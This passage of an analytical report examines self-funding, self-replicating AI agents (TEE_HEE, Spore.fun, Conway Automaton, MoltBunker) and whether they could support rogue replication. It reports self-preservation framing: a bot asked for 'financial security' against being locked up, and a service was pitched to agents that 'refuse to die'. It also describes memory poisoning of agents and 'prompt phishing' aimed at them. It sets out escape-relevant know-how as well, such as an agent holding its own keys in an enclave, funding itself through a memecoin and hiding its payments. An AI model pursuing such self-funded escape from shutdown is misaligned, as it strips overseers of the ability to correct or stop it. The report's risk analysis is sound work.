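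The sample is small, and the researchers recruited part of it by asking interviewees to recommend others, which they acknowledge tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. People who considered building such an agent and decided against it are probably missing. The study is useful for learning what reasons developers give, but not for estimating how common each reason is.

The main reason was distrust of other people. One interviewee, who worked on reducing blockchain risks, explained that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. A developer at a decentralized cloud provider asked how people who deposit money with an agent could know that it has no back door, and saw an enclave as the only solution. Some interviewees also disliked any system that a single company can change at will. These worries are reasonable in an industry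 where developers do run off with their customers' money, and TEE_HEE's method addresses them directly.

Another interviewee went further and said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". The enclave provides no evidence for this. Its proof rules out a dishonest developer, but the model can still be wrong or deceptive, and Hu and colleagues list both among the known faults of language models. If the agent loses a depositor's money on a foolish trade, the absence of human involvement doesn't help the depositor.

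The interviewees also disagreed about what they were building. One pointed out that the models, the logic connecting them and the platforms where agents interact are mostly not on a blockchain, so the agent as a whole isn't decentralized. The developer who recommended enclaves said that his team had no access to its agent's email or Twitter account. But he also described a system in which a single key holder, a group of key holders or a vote controls the agent's updates, which means people can still change the agent even if they can't read its passwords.

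### A kill switch brings the human back

Hu and colleagues point out that if the developer keeps a kill switch, users have to trust the developer again, which they were trying to avoid, but without one, nobody can step in when the agent misbehaves. This had already happened on a social app created by one interviewee, where agents published material that broke the community's norms and nobody could delete it. Another interviewee worried that agents might set themselves harmful goals, and compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

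The dilemma is real, but Hu and colleagues overstate part of it. They write that whoever deploys such an agent cannot shut it down, and that it can run forever as long as it pays for its computing. But TEE_HEE's builders could unplug it at any time. One of the study's interviewees, a developer at a gaming studio, said that most current agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to a model. People can stop the agent, but they can't correct its instructions, undo its posts or get at its money, and stopping it may strand the money for good.

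One interviewee also noted how hard it is to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly and won't start again somewhere else. Attestation can prove that a program is running on a particular machine, but not that it isn't running on any other. This hardly mattered for TEE_HEE, because its password was on one machine, but it would be a serious problem for defenders against rogue replication, who would want to know that they had found the last copy.

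The seven-day release is one way out of the dilemma, since nobody can interfere for a week and after that somebody can. This works well for an art project but would suit an investment fund badly, because depositors would know the exact date on which a human gets the password and would want their money out before then. An interviewee suggested letting human "counselors" veto unusual or risky actions. Attestation could make such a safeguard more credible by showing that the developer hasn't quietly removed it from the running program. Researchers already use enclaves in a similar way to certify how well a model scores on measures of fairness and safety, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The technology can therefore hold a developer to whatever rules the code contains, including one that lets somebody stop the agent.

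### Sealed in, but easily stopped

TEE_HEE does poorly on almost all of the five questions. OpenRouter could cut off its access to the model at any time. Whoever held the OpenRouter account could very likely do the same, because the hidden configuration file contained access keys that people had supplied for outside services. The builders had given up the Twitter password, but they probably still controlled the account that paid for the tweets.

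The agent couldn't obtain computers either. Humans provided its one machine, which needed a particular kind of Intel processor, and the project's list of limitations includes a "single point of failure". If somebody had shut that machine down, there was no second copy to continue running. Keeping the account's password secret also made a second copy harder to arrange, because outsiders would have had to check that any method of passing the password to a new enclave couldn't send it anywhere else. TEE_HEE had little ability to adapt, since it followed a fixed schedule and nobody could update its code. If Twitter had changed its interface during that week, the agent would probably have stopped posting.

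A rogue AI would have little use for the proof. Publishing its code and fingerprint would mainly help people who wanted to identify it, though it might do so to reassure a trading partner. Sole control of its keys would be more useful, because a host that discovered the AI couldn't take its money or accounts. But TEE_HEE got its account from people who wanted it to have one and chose every setting to make the handover work, so its case is little evidence of whether an AI could get that far against somebody's wishes.

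Hu and colleagues write that the project showcased "economic self-sustainability", but the builders don't report in their own account that the agent earned anything or paid any bills. It had a wallet, and strangers could send money to it. The large sums were in a memecoin called $TEE. According to Phala's timeline, somebody created it 34 minutes after the builders announced the agent, and more than two and a half hours before they released the code that would let anyone check their claims. Deep Tide TechFlow reports that the token's market value approached \$50 million within six hours and had fallen back to \$20 million by the time it published its article on 31 October.

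The builders said that they had nothing to do with the token. Phala claims that the attestation makes this easy to verify, but the code can only show that the agent didn't create the token, not what the people around the project did on their own computers. Deep Tide TechFlow repeats a Twitter user's observation that the first address to send money to TEE_HEE's wallet had also bought \$TEE very early. That isn't evidence against the builders, since anyone can send money to a published address. Whoever created the token, its price was not income for the agent. But buyers had put millions of dollars into a token linked to a program that tweeted nonsense every half hour, apparently because they believed that nobody controlled it. Other developers could see that an agent with its own token might not need to find customers.

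## Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, 2024 to 2025: agents funded by their own tokens

Truth Terminal was the first AI agent to become rich from a token. Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher, put the chatbot on Twitter in June 2024. It came out of his project Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of an AI model talk to each other endlessly about the meaning of existence. Within weeks, the bot was publicly negotiating a grant with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

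Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes posts in which the bot asked for \$10,000 to \$15,000 to adjust its model, plus \$20,000 to \$30,000 for "financial security" in case it got locked up or could no longer make money. On 9 July Andreessen sent about \$50,000 in bitcoin, more than the \$45,000 maximum it had requested. Ayrey had personal control of Truth Terminal, edited its code and could have ended it at any moment, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, though the bot's request sounds like the start of a rogue replication story. Protos adds that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person.

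The larger sums came in October 2024, when an anonymous developer launched GOAT, a memecoin, meaning a token whose price rests on attention rather than on earnings. The name referred to a crude internet joke that the bot kept posting about. The developer used Pump.fun, a website for issuing tokens on the Solana blockchain. Traders who had bought GOAT early steered the bot into discussing it until it posted an official endorsement, and the token's total value went from \$4,000 to \$19 million. Ayrey complained that the bot's output was now all "coin shilling", or touting a token, and that he would have to rethink how it handled messages from other users. By the next week GOAT was worth almost \$300 million and the bot's public wallet held more than \$500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

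Accounts differ on who issued GOAT. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal did, but an earlier interview study by Hu and colleagues credits the bot's fans. Ayrey has said that neither he nor the bot created the token, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute it to an anonymous developer. So Truth Terminal is evidence that people will buy a token because an AI talks about it, but not that an AI can issue one and fund itself with the proceeds.

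GOAT's price also appears to have had little to do with facts. DL News reported that it doubled within a day after a widely shared post claimed that Andreessen had paid an AI to help it "escape into the wild", and that the AI had since spawned a token worth \$150 million. People apparently bought GOAT because they mistakenly took this to mean that the bot had created it.

### A token at birth

Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, created Spore.fun because he wanted an agent that issued its own token and covered its own expenses. It opened on 25 December 2024. In an interview with ChainCatcher, *Dialogue DEV Marvin* (2025), he argued that an AI is not truly autonomous while its developer pays for its model calls. Phala rents out the enclaves that the agents ran in, so Tong was also promoting his own product, and any rent the agents paid went to Phala's network.

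A new agent on Spore.fun began by creating a token on Pump.fun. Under the rules described by 0xjs, a pseudonymous crypto journalist, the agent kept 10 percent of the supply. It generated its own Twitter login inside the enclave and posted memes, price announcements and replies to attract buyers. It was supposed to pay for its server out of its holdings. If its token reached a valuation of \$500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the token did not reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent's program would shut itself down and send any remaining money to a common fund.

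Valuation here means the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The first agent's token, SPORE, has a supply of one billion, so a price of a twentieth of a cent would have been enough for a valuation of \$500,000. That valuation doesn't mean that anybody has \$500,000, or that the agent could raise that much by selling tokens.

To create a child, the parent's software copied its settings file, which the project calls a genome, and randomly changed some of the values. These included how often the agent posts, the style of its prompts and the thresholds it uses for managing its funds. The software then created a wallet and a token for the child, which gave the parent 5 percent of the token's supply and kept 10 percent. All the agents used the same language model, and the copying did not involve its weights. A child was a new configuration of the same program, running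 on the same company's servers as its parent.

People influenced Spore.fun's child agents from the start. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of the parent's token voted on proposals that decided the characteristics and purpose of its children. Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, nevertheless describes the agents as "completely free from human intervention", and the first of the project's ten rules is that only AI may create AI.

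### Thirteen descendants

Between January and April 2025, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 Twitter posts by the first Spore.fun agent, all but 946 of them replies to other people. They also traced the agents' tokens and transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each. The blockchain data is the most solid part of the study, because the posts come from only one agent and the developers had an interest in making the project look good. Hu and Rong come from artificial life research, which has long aimed to create a digital population that produces new behaviour indefinitely. Earlier simulations ran in closed worlds and stalled once the programs had exhausted the possibilities. Spore.fun interested them because its agents dealt with real markets and real people.

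The first agent had two children, which the project named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Dividing each generation by the one before gives the average number of children per agent:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

From the third generation on, the agents had too few offspring to replace themselves, so the family was heading for extinction before anyone outside tried to stop it. When Hu and Rong wrote their paper, all thirteen descendants had died and only the original agent survived. On 18 May 2025, its token was valued at \$1.1 million and its wallet held \$114,072.

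Hu and Rong report that they saw every stage of the planned life cycle happen and that self-funding worked as designed. But they give no figures for what any agent earned or paid in rent, so their study can't establish whether any of the fourteen met the break-even condition. It does show that software can open a wallet, issue a token and start a configured copy of itself without a person triggering each action. However, the developers had built every step in advance, and the new copy always had a server available.

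### What the developers had not expected

The developers had not expected money to arrive so fast. One recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed, before either agent had done anything to earn it. If buyers fund an agent before they have seen how it behaves, its early survival depends on market sentiment and hardly at all on its settings.

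The next surprise was snipers, bots or human traders who profit by buying new tokens first. On Pump.fun, the price rises along a fixed curve as people buy, so the earliest buyers pay the least. Blockchain wallets are public, and the snipers watched the ones that paid for new launches. When a parent agent launched a child's token, the snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block, before ordinary buyers could, and left the child without a working market.

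Hu and Rong write that the snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but by their own numbering that is the original agent, which survived, and its children Adam and Eve went on to reproduce. They may mean an early batch of launches that failed. The developers responded with a patch that split the money across seven candidate tokens and kept the one the snipers had affected least. This infuriated legitimate buyers who had chosen one of the other six. A later version launched candidates at random times, monitored who was buying, dropped any candidate that looked suspicious, and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

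The agents were also vulnerable to attack through their memory. Each agent stored every mention and reply it received, and the stored text influenced its later posts. When trolls repeated an insult often enough, the agent started repeating it too. Traders had done much the same to Truth Terminal when their messages led it to endorse GOAT. This weakness is hard to fix because an agent that depends on attention has to read what strangers send it, and 94 percent of the posts in the study were replies.

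Of the surprises, Hu and Rong found a disagreement between Adam and Eve the most revealing. The two had identical settings, but when a developer suggested adding "community DNA" to their children, Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong turned these preferences into policy for their descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly even if many died. Eve's would accept proposals from humans, cap how much each person could contribute and set aside fixed parts of their funds for running costs.

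Hu and Rong call the split "emergent self-determination", but they also explain that the posts were the model's output, shaped by different memories, and not the result of a conscious decision. Even the role of memory is uncertain, because a language model picks words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. A developer asked Adam and Eve only once, and a human then built two sets of rules on their answers. To find out whether the agents' two weeks of separate experience caused the difference, someone would have to ask the same question of many copies with each memory.

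Hu and Rong's list ends with Twitter's limits on the agents. Twitter allows at most 2,400 posts a day, with further caps for each half hour, and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. In April 2025 it also banned inauthentic accounts, which gave it grounds to suspend bots it considers manipulative. Hu and Rong don't report that Twitter suspended any of the agents, and the original agent averaged only about 143 posts a day, far below the daily limit. But Twitter could have cut off the agents' main contact with their buyers at any time.

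### Who did the adapting

Spore.fun's agents were supposed to adapt by natural selection. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper about groups of language-model agents, correctly attributes the selection pressure on them to markets, online attention and interaction rather than a fixed benchmark. But natural selection also requires inherited differences that help some agents survive longer than others, and the results show no evidence of any. By May 2025, all thirteen agents that AI software had "created" were dead, and the only one alive was the first, a human-made agent with no parent or mutations.

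The developers wrote the one clear adaptation, a seven-way launch that defended against snipers. No agent noticed the problem, devised the solution and passed it on to its children. Hu and Rong call the later patch an "evolutionary response at the system level", but this is true only if the system includes the programmers. They also say that the patches were crucial for the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need such protection are living in the wild or in a terrarium.

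Phala still advertises Spore.fun as evolution "without human intervention", but token holders voted on the children's traits, developers rewrote the launch procedure between generations, and the founder wrote the two economic policies. The developers also kept a kill switch that let them end any agent at will. The claim may well be true in the narrower sense that nobody altered an agent while it was running in its enclave, which is roughly what TEE_HEE's builders had shown. The agents ran into a hostile trader within weeks and needed people to write a patch to get them past it, which is reassuring for someone worried about rogue replication. A more capable model might have written the patch itself, but the experiment doesn't show how capable it would have to be.

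### What became of it

In the February 2025 interview, Tong said that SPORE had peaked at a valuation of about \$80 million and that he was now running the project as a separate business. He hoped it would become the most popular place to launch tokens in its part of the crypto market, with human teams adding skills to agents that the platform generated. He attributed its value to "the team + the theme", which is probably accurate, even though the experiment was meant to do without humans.

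On 27 November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* showed the token 99.92 percent below its peak of 1 January 2025, a week after the launch. Its lowest price came on 21 November 2026. At the end of that month, Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* showed a valuation of \$59,917 and less than one cent of trading in 24 hours, though the token still had 18,669 holders.

The original agent has not posted on Twitter since January 2026, according to Solana Compass. Its program may still be running, since Twitter may have blocked the account or the developers may have switched off its posting. Either way, without posting, it has no way to attract buyers. The token will exist as long as the Solana blockchain does, whether or not the agent is still running.

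### Thirteen years of rent

The wallet's stated value of \$114,072 would pay to run a model for about 13 years at MiniMax's estimate of a dollar an hour, but only if the wallet held dollars or something the agent could exchange for dollars at that value. An AI agent with that much money would be alarming, because defenders could not wait for it to run out.

The wallet probably held mostly SPORE. The rules let the agent keep 10 percent of its own token, and 10 percent of a \$1.1 million valuation is \$110,000, almost exactly the amount in the wallet. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs put the valuation at \$40 million and the agent's holdings at \$4.3 million, also roughly 10 percent. By May 2025 both had fallen by 97 percent, as one would expect if the wallet contained little else.

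If the agent still has its tenth of the supply, its runway has developed as follows:

| Date | Valuation of SPORE | Agent's holdings | Runway at \$24 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days after launch | \$40 million | \$4.3 million | 490 years |
| 18 May 2025 | \$1.1 million | \$114,072 | 13 years |
| End of November 2026 | \$59,917 | about \$6,000 | 8 months |

Server rent accounts for very little of this decline. From May 2025 to the end of November 2026, a server at \$24 a day would have cost about \$13,000, while the token's falling price wiped out about \$108,000.

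Even these figures are too generous, because selling a large holding pushes the price down. The agent would sell into a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds a reserve of SPORE and a reserve of ordinary cryptocurrency and swaps one for the other. A standard pool sets its price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. Say it holds *T* tokens and *Y* dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, so that each token costs *Y/T*. If the agent adds *n* tokens, the money left in the pool has to fall to *TY/(T + n)*, and the agent receives the difference. Writing *H* for the quoted value of the agent's tokens, *nY/T*, this comes to

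$$\text{proceeds} = \frac{H\,Y}{H+Y}$$

ignoring fees. However many tokens it sells, the agent can never get more than *Y*, the money that is actually in the pool.

This report has no figure for the pool in May 2025, but two later readings show similar ratios of liquidity to valuation. Solflare's *SPORE Price Today* gives a valuation of \$555,570 and liquidity of \$148,200, or 27 percent of the valuation, and Solana Compass showed 26 percent at the end of November 2026. If the share was also 26 percent in May 2025 and half of the pool was cryptocurrency, *Y* was about \$143,000. Selling all \$114,072 of SPORE at once would then have raised about \$63,000, or seven years of rent, and cut the token's price by more than two-thirds. The same calculation for November 2026 gives about \$3,400, or less than five months of rent.

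Selling slowly might earn the agent more if new buyers keep turning up, but it might also earn less, since every token holder can see the agent's wallet and would have good reason to sell first.

An agent that rents a machine to run its own strong model would pay much more than a dollar an hour, whether the model is busy or idle. The earlier example was DeepSeek-R1 on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip rents for \$2 an hour, a round number chosen only for illustration, the machine costs \$768 a day. At that price, the wallet of May 2025 would have lasted about five months at its quoted value, and less than three after the sale. Halving the rental price would double these periods, but they would still be far short of 13 years.

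### Why more copies don't bring in more money

Someone who buys an agent's memecoin gets only the hope of reselling it for more, whereas a shop that buys a translation from an agent gets something it can use and may come back next month. An agent funded by its own token therefore depends on a stream of new buyers, and every token it sells to pay the rent uses up some of their money. When people lose interest, the income stops, even though the agent does as much work as before.

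Copies don't solve this, because they all compete for the same buyers. Suppose that people who follow this kind of project spend \$2,400 a day on the family's tokens, and that the agents can take out a tenth of that by selling their own holdings without crashing the price. The resulting \$240 a day covers rent for ten agents at \$24 each. A hundred agents would owe \$2,400 a day in rent but still take in only \$240, because posting more doesn't give their readers more money or time.

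The children themselves could attract buyers. Adam and Eve brought in new money, perhaps from people who would never have bought SPORE but were drawn by the spectacle of AI agents breeding. But the second pair of children is less novel than the first, and by the fourth generation four agents produced only one child between them. This decline fits the argument about limited attention but doesn't prove it, because snipers were raiding the launches and the whole memecoin market was slumping in the same months. Copies could also look for separate audiences, in other languages or around other jokes, but each would then have to become famous by itself, which very few memecoins do.

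A rogue AI also can't raise money through a token in secret. It has to tell as many people as possible which token to buy, and the proceeds go into a wallet that anyone can watch. The snipers found each new Spore agent by following the money its parent spent on the launch. Investigators could find a rogue AI's copies the same way, at least until it learned to hide its payments.

Such an AI could still use a token once, to raise starting capital. In its first week the original Spore agent held tokens with a quoted value of \$4.3 million. If it had sold them for a tenth of that and kept the proceeds in stablecoins, it would have had \$430,000, enough to pay rent of \$24 a day for 49 years. It would not have been self-funding by the standard set earlier, because the money would have been a windfall rather than income, but it would not have needed income for decades. An AI trying this would have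 to be lucky enough to become famous, sell while the price was high, and hold a stablecoin whose issuer didn't freeze the money.

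## Conway Automaton and MoltBunker, 2026: servers and copies bought by the agent

People funded Spore.fun's agents by buying their tokens. The developer Sigil Wen wanted an agent that would earn its own money. On 17 February 2026 he announced on X that he had created the first AI that could support, improve and copy itself without human help, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The program is called Automaton, and anyone can download it. Wen's project Conway also sells agents the servers and model calls they need.

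Wen thinks AI systems are already clever enough to support themselves but lack permission to do so. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he complained that a human still has to log in or authorise a payment whenever an AI needs a server or a domain name. His solution was to give the AI a wallet and a shop that doesn't check the buyer's identity.

### A wallet at birth

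To start an automaton, a person runs the program and gives it a name, a first instruction (the "genesis prompt") and a creator's address. According to Conway Research, the program then generates an Ethereum wallet and signs in to Conway's services with it. It then runs the usual agent loop, in which the model receives the agent's balance and history on each turn and picks a tool, such as one that runs code, puts a website online or sends a payment. A second process runs scheduled checks while the loop sleeps.

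The agent's credit balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a frontier model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. If credit falls further, it does the bare minimum while looking for "any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

An automaton can also edit its own source code, install tools and write new skills while it is running. The software logs every change, limits how fast the agent can make changes and protects a few files from editing. If the agent does well, it can reproduce by renting another server, putting money in a new wallet and writing a genesis prompt for the child. Under Wen's manifesto, part of the child's earnings goes back to the parent, according to Cookie (2026) in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*. This resembles the taxed arrangement that Qu and colleagues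 describe, except that the tax goes to the parent agent instead of the developer.

The README, the project's introductory document, lists three commands for the creator, which show the agent's status, display its logs and add money. None of them stops the agent. But the README mentions no enclave, so the host can probably take the agent's money as well as switch it off. Because the creator can add money, an automaton that is still running after six months may have relied on its creator for funds.

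### Paying without an account

Automatons pay through x402, a system developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. The name comes from 402, a status code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required" in the 1990s but websites hardly ever used. When a program requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with this code, a price and a wallet address. The program signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached. The seller then checks the signature, collects the money on a blockchain and delivers what was requested.

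An x402 buyer needs no password, card or proof of identity, only a wallet with enough stablecoins. This removes a real obstacle, because websites try hard to stop bots from opening accounts. Qu and colleagues cite x402 and Google's AP2 as ways a machine could pay without a human. But x402 doesn't oblige anyone to sell, and sellers who accept it can still ask for identification.

Automatons usually buy from Conway Cloud, which offers Linux servers, domain names and access to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Wen announced in the README that he had bought more physical servers so that there would be "more homes for automatons". Although the agents may not need a human's permission to rent a machine, they depend on Wen to keep Conway Cloud running.

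Seven months after Wen's announcement, *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presented EternalSeedBox, a program that pays for its own copies in Bitcoin, and claimed that no earlier self-replicating system had bought physical infrastructure on a commercial market. Its copies run on servers from a third-party marketplace, whose sellers have no stake in the experiment. If the claim is meant to exclude Automaton, the best reason is that Automaton rents servers from its own inventor, which doesn't show that it could rent one from a stranger.

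In June 2026, Allen and colleagues still considered replication onto external infrastructure out of reach. Their view is compatible with Automaton's code doing what the README describes, because Wen built the replication tool, the server that receives the child and the shop that sells the server, so the model only has to use them.

### Three laws in a text file

Every automaton carries a "constitution" that it passes on to its children. The first law forbids harming people, including financially, and overrides everything else, even the agent's own survival. The second requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids deception but lets the agent keep its reasoning and strategy from strangers.

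COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that giving a system rules doesn't make it follow them. The agent's own software protects the constitution from editing, but the agent can edit most of that software. Even if the constitution stays intact, the agent could interpret words such as "harm" and "genuine value" in ways that suit it. COAI Research also points out that the project includes no outside tests of whether automatons obey the constitution.

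The objection is strongest for an agent that is nearly broke. Its constitution requires it to accept death rather than break the first law, but its survival rules direct it to seek any path to revenue. It faces its hardest ethical decisions at this point, after it has switched to its cheapest model, which is the least able to handle them.

COAI Research goes too far in claiming that the design "architecturally mandates" the conditions for self-preservation and resistance to shutdown. The model's weights stay the same whether the agent prospers or fails, so bankruptcy doesn't train it. The model receives a low balance as a line of text. Researchers could test whether a given model responds by cheating, but nobody seems to have published such a test on automatons. COAI Research itself thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

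A person can also get around the constitution much more easily by deleting the three laws before starting the automaton, since the program is open source.

### Thousands of agents and no accounts

The only numbers on how many automatons there have been, and whether any earned enough to support themselves, come from Wen. Two days after the announcement, he said thousands of them were contacting GitHub, which hosts the code, to look for updates. He also said he was loading server credits \$1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

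If \$1,000 lasted ten minutes, the agents would have been using \$144,000 a day, enough to run 6,000 of them at the \$24 a day used earlier. That fits with "thousands", but nobody can sustain that spending for long on personal credit cards. Wen may have been buying capacity that the agents then paid him for, or he may have been giving it away. If he was giving it away, his figures show how fast automatons spend money, the opposite of what he set out to prove.

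Wen was vague about earnings. He said that agents which had found profitable strategies, on the betting site Polymarket or by selling software subscriptions, had no reason to advertise them. Human traders also keep quiet about profitable strategies, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with no example of an automaton that covered its costs. Wen expected most to fail and a few to do very well, as start-ups do.

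Interest in the project is easier to document. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* lists 4,524 GitHub stars about three months after the project began. Users star projects they like or want to bookmark, and many of those who starred this one have probably never run it.

There appear to be no published figures on how many automatons earned more than they spent, how many reproduced or how many were still running a month later, though the design makes much of this possible to count. Each automaton is supposed to enter itself in a public registry on Base, a blockchain, and its wallet is public. A researcher could list the registered wallets, follow the payments from parents to children and see when each wallet stopped making transactions, much as Hu and Rong did for Spore.fun. Identifying the source of income would be harder, since a payment from a customer can look the same as a gift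 from the creator.

Critics also dispute that the agents improve themselves. Cookie mentions a complaint that Automaton's "autonomous evolution" only updates software packages and models, with no learning from experience. According to the README, the agent can also rewrite its own code. But its most valuable upgrade is probably switching to a newer model, which other people develop.

An automaton that edits its own code can also introduce an error that loses its money. Moonwell, a crypto lending service, lost \$1.78 million that February because of an error in code that Claude Opus 4.6 had partly written. Moonwell had human developers, but an automaton that makes such an error in its own payment code may have nobody to catch it.

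### What an AI can earn by working

Without accounts from the automatons, the best available evidence is how well AI models do paid work in tests. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index's leaderboard of 10 November 2026. The 2.5 percent success rate that made freelancing look hopeless in 2025 is therefore badly out of date.

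The test consists of 240 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with a median price of \$200. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. If clients paid full price for successes and nothing otherwise, the best model of October 2025 would have earned an average of \$5 per attempt at a \$200 job, and Fable 5.2 would earn \$82.60.

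Each attempt also costs money. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave the spending limit per project as \$50 for most models and \$150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent breaks even on jobs priced at

$$P = \frac{c}{p}$$

For the five leading models this gives:

| Model | Success rate | Expected income from a \$200 job | Break-even price if an attempt costs \$50 | Break-even price if an attempt costs \$150 |
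|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | \$82.60 | \$121 | \$363 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | \$42.60 | \$235 | \$704 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | \$41.60 | \$240 | \$721 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | \$35.80 | \$279 | \$838 |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% | \$34.20 | \$292 | \$877 |

At \$50 an attempt, only Fable 5.2 makes money on the median job, and at \$150 no model does. The true costs are probably lower, because the Center chose these limits so that most attempts would stay below them. A few expensive jobs also raise the average job's value to about \$580, nearly three times the median. Fable 5.2 would make a profit on average even at \$150 an attempt, provided it succeeds as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. In July the Center found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer, which is some reason to think Fable 5.2 might do so.

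An agent could improve its odds by choosing its jobs. Models do best at audio, images, reports and data collection, and worst at projects where many files must fit together, such as architectural drawings.

But the agent would have trouble telling which of its finished work is good enough to send. The Center's AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 also passed off a picture from an image generator as a rendering of a 3D model that was crude and unfinished, and a client who noticed this would be unlikely to hire it again.

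Even the best model would disappoint nearly six clients in ten, and the test also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. The model receives the job and all the files, so it doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or handle a complaint. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do a job from start to finish.

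Still, agents' inability to earn money has become a much weaker obstacle in one year. A well-run agent with the best model could now plausibly cover its costs in some lines of work, at least until competitors with the same model drive prices down.

It would need the best model, though, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own all five in the table. An agent that switched to an open-weight model to escape these companies would probably earn less, and it would have higher fixed costs if it rented the chips itself. A machine that can run DeepSeek-R1 costs an illustrative \$768 a day, so the agent would need almost four accepted \$200 jobs a day to pay for the hardware alone.

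### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, answered Wen's announcement on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong", as ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reported. He mainly objected that Wen was increasing the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning how far an AI can go before a human notices the results and corrects it. He thought that this only produces slop that helps nobody for now, but that it raises the risk of an outcome humans can't undo once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

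Buterin doesn't think anyone can stop AI from improving exponentially, so he wants people to work on its direction instead of its speed. In January 2025 he had already called independent, self-replicating AI the wrong way to build the technology and favored tools that extend human abilities.

He also said Automaton wasn't sovereign, because its models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on central companies, which Ethereum exists to reduce. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* points out that attaching a wallet to a centralized model doesn't decentralize it. An automaton can choose Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, but if it buys the model's answers from Conway Cloud, it has only switched suppliers.

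Both objections are right, but fixing one problem makes the other worse. As long as automatons depend on a few large companies, somebody can still cut them off, and the feedback distance is shorter than Wen's slogans imply. If Wen responded to the criticism about centralization by moving his agents to the networks described in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which sell model answers by contract, the agents would be more sovereign and Buterin would have more reason to worry about them.

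Wen doesn't seem to have answered Buterin point by point in public. The closest Wen came was to argue, in the interview of the same day, that it is safer to develop such agents in the open, where everyone can watch them evolve, than in secret. Open code does help critics, and COAI Research could examine the constitution because Wen had published it. But the code doesn't show what thousands of running agents are doing with their money, and Wen chose to be vague about that.

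### MoltBunker's missing customers

MoltBunker offered to host existing agents. Its intended customers were agents running on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a commercial model into a personal assistant with access to its user's files, messages and accounts. In late January 2026, many OpenClaw users sent their agents to Moltbook, a new social network for bots, where some posts were about escaping human control.

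*The rise of Moltbook* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a GitHub repository for "a bunker for AI bots who refuse to die" appeared on 30 January. The project promised that agents could clone themselves onto servers around the world, inside encrypted containers (sealed packages of software), and pay with a crypto token called BUNKER. It advertised no logs and no kill switch.

There is no good evidence for the claim by Mission Cloud, a company blog, that the agents had built this themselves, without their owners. Edwards couldn't confirm it and thought it more likely that a human had seen a way to extract cryptocurrency from OpenClaw users by advertising to their agents. He called this "prompt phishing".

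Moltbook is also poor evidence of what bots do on their own. About 17,000 human accounts controlled its 770,000 registered agents, and several people have admitted to writing some of the most alarming posts themselves. Until Moltbook fixed a fault in its database, anyone could have rewritten any post.

Michael Riegler, a security researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, looked into MoltBunker in early February. In Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* (2026), he judged it a sophisticated crypto scam. He expected someone to promote it on Moltbook, where other bots would treat it as a way to survive and put their owners' money into it. At that point, nobody had done so.

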